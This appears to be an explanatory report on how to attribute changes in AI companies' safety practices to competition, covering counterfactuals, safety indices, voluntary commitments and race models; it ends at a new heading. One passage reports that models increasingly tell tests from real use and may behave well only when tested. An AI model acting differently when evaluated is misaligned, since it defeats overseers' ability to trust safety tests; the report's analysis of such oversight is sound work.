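# Methods for attributing changes in AI companies' safety practice to competitive pressure

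## What it means to say that competition changed a company's safety practice

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which many sources still call xAI). NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi among their leading Chinese rivals.

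Most of these companies have adopted measures to keep their models from causing serious harm, and many observers believe that competition is now weakening them. In March 2026 Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* described companies as "loosening safety guardrails in the race to be first". That description contains two claims, that the guardrails loosened and that the race caused the loosening. A reader can check the first by comparing the old and new documents, but checking the second requires working out what the companies would have done without the race.

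### What safety practice covers

Safety practice means what a company promises, spends, does and publishes to keep its AI systems from causing harm. Companies make most of these promises in safety frameworks, which are published rules that link tests and safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025.

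Spending covers staff, computing power and time. Procedures include automated tests and red-teaming, in which specialists try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questions. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes both procedures at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main disclosure is the system card, which a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.

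These parts can change in different directions. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened a promise by narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. In November, it put off training its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Whether Anthropic's safety practice got weaker in 2026 therefore has no single answer, and anyone making a claim about causes has to say which part they mean.

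### Race to the bottom and race to the top

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account of a race to the bottom. When speed brings a decisive advantage, a company that cuts back on safety work gains time, and its rivals cut back to keep up. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but all of them invest less in safety than they would have preferred. Economists call this a collective action problem because no company can fix it by slowing down alone.

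Concern that competition would weaken AI safety predates ChatGPT. The political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a high-stakes race makes all parties more willing to cut corners on safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI expressed concern in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Formal race models can produce the same result. In one from the University of Chicago, each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter.

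Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the opposite claim and calls it a race to the top. He argues that a company can lead the rest of the industry to improve by showing that responsible practices are workable, because other companies can adopt its published safety techniques and have to compete with it for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He also grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". Amodei has a stake in this account being believed. Outsiders cannot check the recruiting story because he names neither a company nor a practice.

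*Don't rely on a race to the top* grants that competition pushes companies to fix faults that upset customers, such as unreliable models. A harder problem, raised in *Two Anthropics*, is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have written frameworks resembling Anthropic's without copying anyone, because they are similar companies facing similar regulators. The same objection applies to the race to the bottom, since companies that drop the same test may be copying a rival or may each have found the test useless.

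*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety, and concludes that competition's effects "need to be established within the setting being assessed".

### Competitive pressure as a slope

"Competition" can refer to the number of companies, the closeness of the race or the mood of the executives. Dafoe has offered something more exact. Let *p* be a company's probability of winning, *x* its own investment in winning and *y* the investment of its rivals. Competitive pressure is then the slope of *p* against *x* with *y* held fixed:

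competitive pressure = ∂*p*/∂*x*

AI companies compete mostly by putting effort into speed, so competitive pressure here means how much a company's chance of winning or keeping a lead depends on putting more effort into speed. There is no such pressure if luck alone decides the winner, or if a company is so far ahead or behind that extra effort makes no difference. The pressure can become strong when companies are nearly level and extra effort improves performance.

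On this definition, a rival's launch can raise or lower the pressure on a company. It raises the pressure if it turns the company's comfortable lead into a close race, and lowers it if it puts the rival out of reach. Counting rivals or launches is therefore a rough substitute for measuring the slope.

A company's incentive to hurry also depends on the value of winning, which the slope does not include. If winning is worth *V*, the reward for a little more effort is roughly *V* × ∂*p*/∂*x*. A company that comes to expect a much larger market therefore has more reason to hurry, even if the race is no closer than before. An analyst who sees it hurry could easily, and wrongly, attribute the whole change to its rivals.

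Dafoe was answering a reader who objected that competition often improves safety, since buyers will pay for it, and that the trouble with AI comes from harm to third parties. He agreed that competition rewards safety when it helps a company win, so he suggested using "safety" in this context only for the part that does not contribute to performance. But he argued that the problem can arise without third-party harm, because a competitor can rationally accept more danger to itself in order to keep up. Harm to outsiders, he said, makes the problem much worse. If he is right, the same pressure could lead a company to lengthen its tests for embarrassing failures and shorten its tests for rare catastrophic ones. A study that measured only total testing hours would miss both effects.

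### The counterfactual, with an invented example

A counterfactual is what the company would have done if the competitive pressure had been different and everything else had been the same. The company and numbers in the following example are invented.

A company tests each new model for 40 days before release. A rival launches a strong model, and the company tests its next model for only 15 days. Testing has fallen by 25 days. But the company had already bought automated tests, and these would have cut the period to 25 days with no launch at all. The launch accounts for the gap between 25 and 15:

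- total fall: 40 − 15 = 25 days
- fall that would have happened anyway: 40 − 25 = 15 days
- fall due to the rival's launch: 25 − 15 = 10 days

Competition explains 10 of the 25 days lost, or 40%.

Good records would show the 40 days and the 15, but no record shows the counterfactual 25, because it describes something that did not happen. The estimate of the launch's effect depends heavily on that number. If the company would otherwise have kept testing for 40 days, the launch explains the whole fall. If it would have cut testing to 15 days anyway, the launch explains none of it. If it would have cut testing to 10 days, the launch made it test for five days longer, perhaps because its managers feared a botched release next to a strong rival.

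The 10 days also measure only the effect of one launch, not the full effect of competition. The company already had rivals when it settled on 40 days, and without them it might have tested for 60.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both competitive pressure and safety practice, and so can make one appear to cause the other when it doesn't. Suppose an industry-wide technical advance let the rival launch early and also let the company automate its tests. The launch and the shorter testing would then appear together even if the launch had no influence on the testing. A mediator is a step through which competition affects safety practice. Suppose instead that the company bought the automated tests because the launch had alarmed it. Without the launch, it would not have bought them, so the counterfactual would be 40 days, and competition would account for all 25 days lost.

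Because the purchase is the same in both cases, an analyst can tell them apart only by finding out why the company bought the tests. The analyst should subtract the purchase's effect in the first case but not in the second.

### Four questions that often run together

Arguments about AI companies and competition tend to slide between four questions:

1. Did safety practice change?
2. Did competition contribute to the change?
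3. How much of the change did competition cause?
4. Did the change make anyone less safe?

The best evidence on whether practice changed concerns what companies promised. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments that the companies added. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no human other than the author checked it. Zhu does not infer intent from the pattern or test whether competition produced it.

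Competition can affect a company's safety practice even when the practice stays the same. If the invented company had kept testing for 40 days, but without competition would have moved to 60 as its models grew more dangerous, competition would have reduced testing by 20 days. The effect of competition is also hard to judge in a real case, Anthropic's postponement in November 2026. According to Mathur, Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The postponement shows that competitive pressure did not rule out a delay, but not how long Anthropic would have waited with no rivals behind it.

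Showing that competition contributed to a change also requires different evidence from measuring how much it contributed. A memo in which managers cite a rival's launch as a reason for cutting a test could establish that competition contributed, but not how many days of testing were lost because of it. A statistical comparison across companies might estimate the average number of days lost without showing why any one company made the change.

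Shorter testing is a change in safety practice, but showing that competition caused it does not show that competition raised the risk to people. The invented company's automated tests might find in 15 days everything that its staff used to find in 40. Bengio and colleagues judge that evidence on how well risk management practices work in the real world is limited, partly because companies report few incidents. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaves well only when tested could pass a long test as easily as a short one.

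### Why a simple correlation fails

Competition and the weakening of some safety practices have both grown since 2022, but that does not show that one caused the other, because much else changed over the same years. Models became far more capable, which changed both what companies stood to gain and how models were tested. Revenue rose, though *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that many of the companies still run enormous losses, and that their owners probably feel pressure to survive as well as to dominate the market. A company short of cash may cut its testing even without a rival.

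Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models when it revised its framework, Axios reported, and NDTV quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI, wins". Such political pressure can both speed up the race and weaken the demand for caution, which makes politics a confounder. Politics may also be a mediator. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, says that race dynamics feed lobbying for deregulation. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, described the reverse to Axios, saying that the companies brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years. If both are right, adjusting for politics removes part of the effect of competition, while ignoring politics overstates it.

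The bias can also make competition appear to improve safety practice. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, a year of intense rivalry, but more capable and more worrying models are at least as likely an explanation as the rivalry.

More data of the same kind would not help much, because there are only about a dozen companies to compare and all these trends rose together over the same few years. Statistical adjustment therefore has little independent variation to work with. The timing of a change is also weak evidence on its own. NDTV cites a count of 16 models launched by ten Chinese companies in September 2026 and puts the major American companies at 10 to 12 or more launches and updates in the same month. At that rate, almost any change in safety practice falls within days of a rival's release.

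Researchers need an identification strategy, a research design that separates the effect of one cause from the effects of others. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses one to study a related subject, independent researchers who search other people's software for security flaws. Under Anthropic's Project Glasswing, selected firms received Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find such flaws, and so began competing with the independent researchers who searched their code. Independent researchers who searched those firms' code faced this competition from April 2026 (from May in IBM's case). Those who searched other non-Chinese code faced it only after an expansion in June. Those who searched Chinese code never faced it, because firms in China have no access to Anthropic's models.

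The study compares these groups, so a trend that affected all the researchers alike cancels out. The remaining difference can reasonably count as the effect of the new competitor if the groups would otherwise have changed in similar ways. To study testing time or safety staff in the same way, a researcher would need a company, product or period that was largely unaffected by a rise in competitive pressure, and a trustworthy record of the safety practice on both sides of the comparison.

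## Records of safety practice and their errors

Nobody keeps a continuous record of how AI companies test and safeguard their models. An analyst who wants to compare safety practice before and after a change in competition must piece one together from company documents, outside reviews and press reports. Some of these sources describe what a company promised and others what it did, and a data series that mixes the two can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to competition.

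### What an analyst can measure

| Record | Who produces it | How often | Promises or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of safety frameworks | The company | At irregular revisions | Promises |
| System cards | The company | Usually with each major model | Conduct, as the company describes it |
| Days of testing | Companies, evaluators and journalists, in scattered remarks | No schedule | Conduct |
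| Outside evaluators' access | The company, sometimes the evaluator | Around major releases | Conduct |
| Staff and computing power for safety | The company, sometimes former employees | Occasional announcements | Promises if announced beforehand, conduct if reported afterwards |
| Published safety research | Company researchers | Continuously | Conduct, but only the part the company publishes |
| Scores from outside reviewers | Nonprofits and academics | From twice a year to once only | Usually both |

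Framework versions are the easiest of these to use, because an analyst can compare two of them line by line, as Zhu did. But they record only promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold. That situation may not have come up yet, so a company can withdraw such a pledge without doing anything differently that year.

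Companies also sometimes act against rules they keep on paper. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable marks for quality but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticize the company. The institute also found no procedure linking breaches of xAI's risk thresholds to the company's release decisions. A study that counted thresholds would credit xAI with a safeguard that has little practical force.

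System cards are closer to a record of what a company did because they report tests it has already run, but the company still chooses what to include. If a test appears in one card but not the next, the company may have dropped it or run it without reporting it.

Days of testing would be the most direct measure of haste, but the number depends on when counting starts. It can start when testers receive the final model, or months earlier when they begin testing an unfinished version. The invented company whose testing fell from 40 days to 15 would have lost only 5 days overall if it had moved 20 days of work to earlier versions. Outsiders rarely learn enough to tell whether testing was cut or moved, and much of what they know comes from press reports, such as those of a sharp fall in OpenAI's testing time.

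Counting outside evaluations has a similar weakness, since an evaluator that depends on the company for money may be less willing to report bad results. The institute's 2026 survey therefore asks companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and its commercial dependence on them. Earlier editions did not ask about these ties in the same way, so an analyst cannot easily trace evaluators' independence in earlier years.

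Even less information is available on spending. The institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) because companies rarely disclose it. Research output is easier to count, but the totals depend on which papers and companies are included. The institute's tally starts from AI Lab Watch, a tracker that Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, and adds later papers and companies that the tracker left out. A company's total can therefore rise because a tally has begun to cover it, even if the company is publishing no more than before.

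### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It publishes the index twice a year. The fourth edition, summer 2026, was released in July and covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026. The indicators fall into six domains:

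- Risk Assessment (6 indicators)
- Current Harms (9)
- Safety Frameworks (4)
- Existential Safety (4)
- Governance and Accountability (4)
- Information Sharing (10)

Most of the evidence is public: system cards, research papers, policy documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, and five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then read the evidence. Each was assigned some or all of the domains and gave every company a letter grade in each one. They used absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

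The institute converts the letter grades to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, down to 0 for an F), averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain therefore counts equally, so the four Safety Frameworks indicators together carry as much weight as the ten on Information Sharing.

For questions about cause, the domain grades are more useful than the overall one. Safety Frameworks covers what companies have written down, Risk Assessment covers the tests they have run, and much of Current Harms covers how their models perform on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Alibaba Cloud scored lower than Meta on Risk Assessment (F against D+) but higher on Current Harms (C- against D-). Averaging the two grades would hide the difference between a company that documents its testing poorly and one whose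 models do badly on the benchmarks and in the other evidence of harm.

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Because companies also decide what to disclose, it has trouble telling whether a company that reports little safety work is doing little or just not disclosing it.

The graders' own views may also affect the scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. A constant bias would distort comparisons between companies more than comparisons of one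 company over time. But the institute's editions have other problems as a record of change.

### Why the editions do not form a clean series

The institute tries to keep its indicators stable, and 35 of the 37 come from the winter 2025 edition. The two new ones, both in the Current Harms domain, cover how companies respond to serious incidents and the military use of their models. A company that sold the same services to the same armed forces in both periods could therefore get a lower grade in the second. Each expert gives one letter grade for the whole domain, so nobody can work out what the grade would have been without the new indicators.

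The panel also changed slightly when Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joined it. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a company's score changed because the same experts changed their minds or because different experts graded it. One new member among seven probably has a small effect, but some published changes are also very small, and it could matter for those. OpenAI, for example, fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

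Missing answers may also affect a company's ranking. When xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition, it dropped from fourth place to seventh. Some of that drop may reflect worse practice, and some may reflect the loss of information that only xAI could have supplied.

For this edition, the institute also gave the experts a summary of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois as a baseline for the companies' obligations. It told them that the summary was context and did not set the grades, but an expert who has just read what the law will require may grade a vague framework more harshly than before. Experts may also expect more of companies as models become more dangerous, so a company's grade could fall even if its practices stayed the same.

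Finally, companies may react to the index. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies. If he is right, a company might publish a whistleblowing policy to get a better grade, and an analyst who looked only at its rivals would miss the reason.

The index has four editions, which is too few to separate these influences from competition statistically. It is better suited to comparing companies within one edition, or to finding a specific change that an analyst can then check in the original documents.

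### The White House commitments

Another approach is to look for evidence that companies kept a fixed list of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration secured from AI companies, beginning in July 2023. The commitments included red-teaming models, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety, and sixteen companies had signed by July 2024.

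The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They searched for documents that the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and used no leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team discussed the rest until it settled on a score.

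The average company scored 52%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple had the lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's text also gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83%, but its own group averages work out only if those two scored about 75% each.)

A zero means that the search did not find sufficient evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not disclosing how it guards its weights. A high score can also be misleading. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even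 when a company's other actions worked against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Six of the 16 companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those six averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 39%. The Forum's members include the companies in the closest race, but this gap does not show that racing improves safety practice. The White House wrote the commitments with the most advanced models in mind, and some of the other signatories mostly do not develop models at all. The researchers also suspect that the commitments fitted the business practices of the earliest signatories better.

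The study has no matching scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether any company changed its behavior after signing. The researchers recognize this and recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, especially whether they acted differently from how they would have acted without the commitment. To attribute a change to competition, an analyst similarly needs to know how the company would have acted without competitive pressure.

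### How disclosure laws can change the record

Until recently companies decided for themselves how much to publish about safety, but this is changing. The institute lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as state laws that are in force or due to take effect, alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks. According to the institute, these still sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

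A fuller document may describe new safeguards, or it may describe for the first time what the company was already doing. A score based on company documents depends on both:

recorded share = share of practices the company carries out × share of those that it documents

A hypothetical company carries out 20 of the 30 safety practices on a list but documents only 15, so an outside reviewer records 50%. A disclosure law then takes effect, and the company documents 18. The recorded share rises to 60%, though the company still carries out the same 20 practices.

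If a rival launched a strong model in the same month, a hasty analyst could read the rise as evidence of a race to the top. Competition can also lower the recorded share. If the company starts to worry that its test reports help rivals and documents only 12 practices, the share falls to 40%, even though competition has not reduced the testing.

Laws that penalize companies for breaking their own published rules can also make their promises look weaker. They give a company a reason to remove any rule it is not sure it can keep, even one it intends to keep following. This could explain some of the weakening that Zhu counted in company frameworks.

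An analyst can guard against these errors by separating the items a law newly requires from those it does not affect. If only the required items improve, the law is the more likely explanation. Independent measurements, such as benchmark tests run by universities, also help, though they show how a model behaves, not how long the company spent checking it.

### Two testing-time figures with no traceable source

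Data on testing time are so scarce that any precise figure attracts attention. Two such figures circulate online, and both appear on machine-compiled wiki pages. One is a table listing cuts of roughly 70% to 85% in several kinds of safety testing at AI companies after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The other is an estimate, credited to the research organization RAND, that competitive pressure shortened safety evaluations by 40–60%. Either figure, if sound, would be among the most important facts about AI competition.

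The table appears in Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics*. It also appears in *Racing Dynamics*, a "research report" on a related site, with the same numbers of weeks but different percentages.

| Activity | Weeks before | Weeks after | Cut according to Longterm Wiki | Cut according to *Racing Dynamics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safety evaluation | 12–16 | 4–6 | 70% | 68–70% |
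| Red-team assessment | 8–12 | 2–4 | 75% | 75–80% |
| Alignment testing | 20–24 | 6–8 | 68% | 68–75% |
| External review | 6–8 | 1–2 | 80% | 80–87% |

Longterm Wiki attributes the table to an analysis of public safety reports from major AI labs, but does not name any report, company or model, or explain the analysis's method. The percentages also do not follow from the numbers of weeks. A fall from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 could be anything from 50% (12 to 6) to 75% (16 to 4), and the midpoints give 64%.

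Another table on the same page contradicts the first. It says that after ChatGPT's launch, Google spent two weeks on safety evaluation for its Bard chatbot and Microsoft spent three weeks on Copilot, while the first table gives four to six weeks for that period. The page also claims that safety budgets fell from 12% to 6% of research spending and that turnover among safety evaluation staff rose by 340%, but gives no source for these numbers.

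The research report cites an "existing knowledge base page" as the source of its version of the table. That page is apparently the wiki page or an earlier copy of it, so the second table is a copy of the first and adds no evidence.

The RAND figure has a similar history. Longterm Wiki states it in one sentence, which also appears on another wiki page, also titled *Racing Dynamics*. The wiki cites RAND's *Extending Russia*, a study of military, economic and political policy options toward Russia. The research report then quotes the wiki's wording as RAND's own.

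The research report discusses one example of RAND's work on the AI race, which it dates to 2024. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mathematically models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. It explicitly leaves out the specific tactics of firms. The model assumes that a country can always speed up by shifting resources away from reducing risk, so it cannot be used to measure how far companies have done so. The research report's bibliography lists two further RAND publications, on international security and AI governance, but does not connect either to the figure.

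As far as the citations can be traced, no primary document supports either number. Both lead back to the same wiki text, so the research report is wrong to call the RAND figure an independent estimate that corroborates the table. The figures also disagree, since the RAND figure, a cut of 40–60%, is below every percentage in the table.

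## What models and laboratory experiments predict

Company records don't show how a company would have behaved under different competition, but race models offer a way to calculate it. The modeler specifies what each company wants and what it gives up with each choice, then works out how it would behave with more rivals, closer rivals or rivals that know more about each other. The results depend on these assumptions, so they cannot show that competition changed any real company's practice. But an analyst can use them to decide what to look for in company records and which findings would count against the race explanation.

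### Prize, trade-off and shared harm

Race models usually assume that being first brings a prize, such as a commercial lead that rivals cannot easily reverse. They also assume that effort spent on safety slows a company down and that a catastrophe harms every company, including the careful ones.

Together these assumptions can produce a race to the bottom. A company that cuts safety work gets all of the added speed but bears only part of the added danger. If it keeps up that work, it is less likely to win the prize and is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, who co-authored the race model, uses this logic to explain why firms might race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks) even if they expect it to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they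 took part, so they may as well try to win.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Later work still builds on a short model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Its rules are:

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
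- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When *µ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

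Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *ε* × *se*/*µ*.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it *ε*/*n*.

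In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

The slope that defines competitive pressure is 1/*µ* in this model, and it does not depend on the number of teams. Adding teams still lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own project dangerous. A company's safety can therefore fall when rivals enter, even if extra speed improves its chances of winning no more than it did before. Analysts should record the number of frontier companies separately from how close the race is.

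The equilibrium depends on what the teams know. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability and *Δ* is the leader's advantage over the second-place team. The risks come from the paper's formulas with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2.

| What teams know | Safety level (never above 1) | Disaster risk, 2 teams | Disaster risk, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 33% | 67% |
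| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e*, for the leader | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row, but it can lower the risk under other assumptions. When each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more (*µ* = 10), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first against four rivals than against one.

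The prediction about a narrowing gap comes from the last row, where the leader chooses just enough safety that the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60% risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%.

In the two-team column, the danger is also greater when teams know about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, not even their own. When enmity and *µ* are both low, though, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

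Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. (Their paper came out in 2023 as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.) In their own model, a lead raises the probability of winning without guaranteeing it, and they vary how decisive it is. With public knowledge, rivals cut corners if they learn that they are close and compete less if they learn that they are far apart. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Several AI companies sell frontier models side by side, so today's commercial race probably resembles the paper's less decisive cases more than the original model.

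Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. In their model, risk rises as the losers' safety has more effect on the outcome, because weaker competitors cut more corners and every competitor is tempted to rely on the others' precautions. An analyst who studied only the leading company would miss this part of the risk.

### Shared budgets and the part due to competition

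*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

In the model, firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Dziuda says that where there are few firms, extra resources may let them spend on safety too. A large funding round could therefore improve one company's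 safety practice and weaken another's, and a study that ignored funding could attribute either change to a rival. The main results of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concern the number of firms and their resources, and do not cover a shrinking lead or better information about rivals.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, has tried to calculate how much of a race is due to competition. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that race take 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months, and the probability is about 4%.

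Two forces separate these outcomes. One is the contest for the prize. The other is that each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. Gan measures their strength by how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, the answer is 0.25% a month, the ordinary cost of waiting (*r*). A racing lab adds the cost of falling behind (*c*), which Gan's figures imply is about 2.5%. It also counts only a third of the danger, which triples the reduction it demands:

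required reduction = *N* × (*r* + *c*) = 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) ≈ 8.3% a month

The race raises the figure by about 8 percentage points. If the contest is removed first, the figure falls to 0.75%, so competition seems to explain about 94% of the increase. If the labs instead take all the danger into account first, the figure falls to 2.75%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only another 2.5 points, or 31% of the increase.

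Gan finds the same dependence on order in the probability of catastrophe. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but the average over both orders is 65%. In a version where racing carries a 25% risk, the corresponding figures are 69% and 44%. When two causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no single answer to how much of a change competition caused, even with perfect data.

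Gan's percentages come from a model and do not measure real competition. He set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so whatever the other forces in the model cannot explain is attributed to competition. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it describes how fast companies develop AI, not how long they test it.

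Adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger does not depend on the number of labs. If every new lab adds its own danger, each may slow down, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations. A study that found individual companies becoming more careful after a rival entered would therefore not show that the industry had become safer.

The models also differ on how rivals respond when one company holds back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals slow down if the commitment is credible. Gan finds that they slow down only partially, and that their response depends on how the prize works. Anthropic's postponement of its next model in November 2026 could test these predictions if outsiders learned what its rivals had planned before the announcement.

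### Turning the predictions into patterns

Together the models suggest some patterns that an analyst could look for.

| Event | Fits the race explanation | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| A new company reaches the frontier | Established companies give safety a smaller share of their resources | The share stays the same or rises |
| A rival nearly catches the leader | The leader shortens tests or drops safeguards | The leader changes nothing, or companies outside the close race cut just as much |
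| A company learns that a rival is closer than it thought | It cuts safety work after the news | It had already decided on the cuts |
| A company learns that a rival is further behind than it thought | It takes more time over safety | It cuts as much as it would after bad news |

The last two rows are especially useful because they separate the effect of competition from a general trend. For example, falling test costs would shorten testing regardless of what a company learned about its rivals.

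None of these patterns is decisive, because reasonable models give different results. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that the effect of a gap between rival states depends on how hostile they are to each other. Emery and colleagues summarize related work by the same three researchers, in which a larger gap raises the risk of disaster between bitter rivals and lowers it between milder ones. Better information can also help companies restrain each other. In a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh, as described by Gan, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to maintain a slower pace.

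A lack of response to a rival's launch is also hard to interpret. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does if the risk is low relative to the profits. The firm's motive is competitive, but news about the rival would not change its behavior. A study of launch dates could find no effect in an industry like this, even though competition had weakened safety throughout.

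### How competition could raise safety

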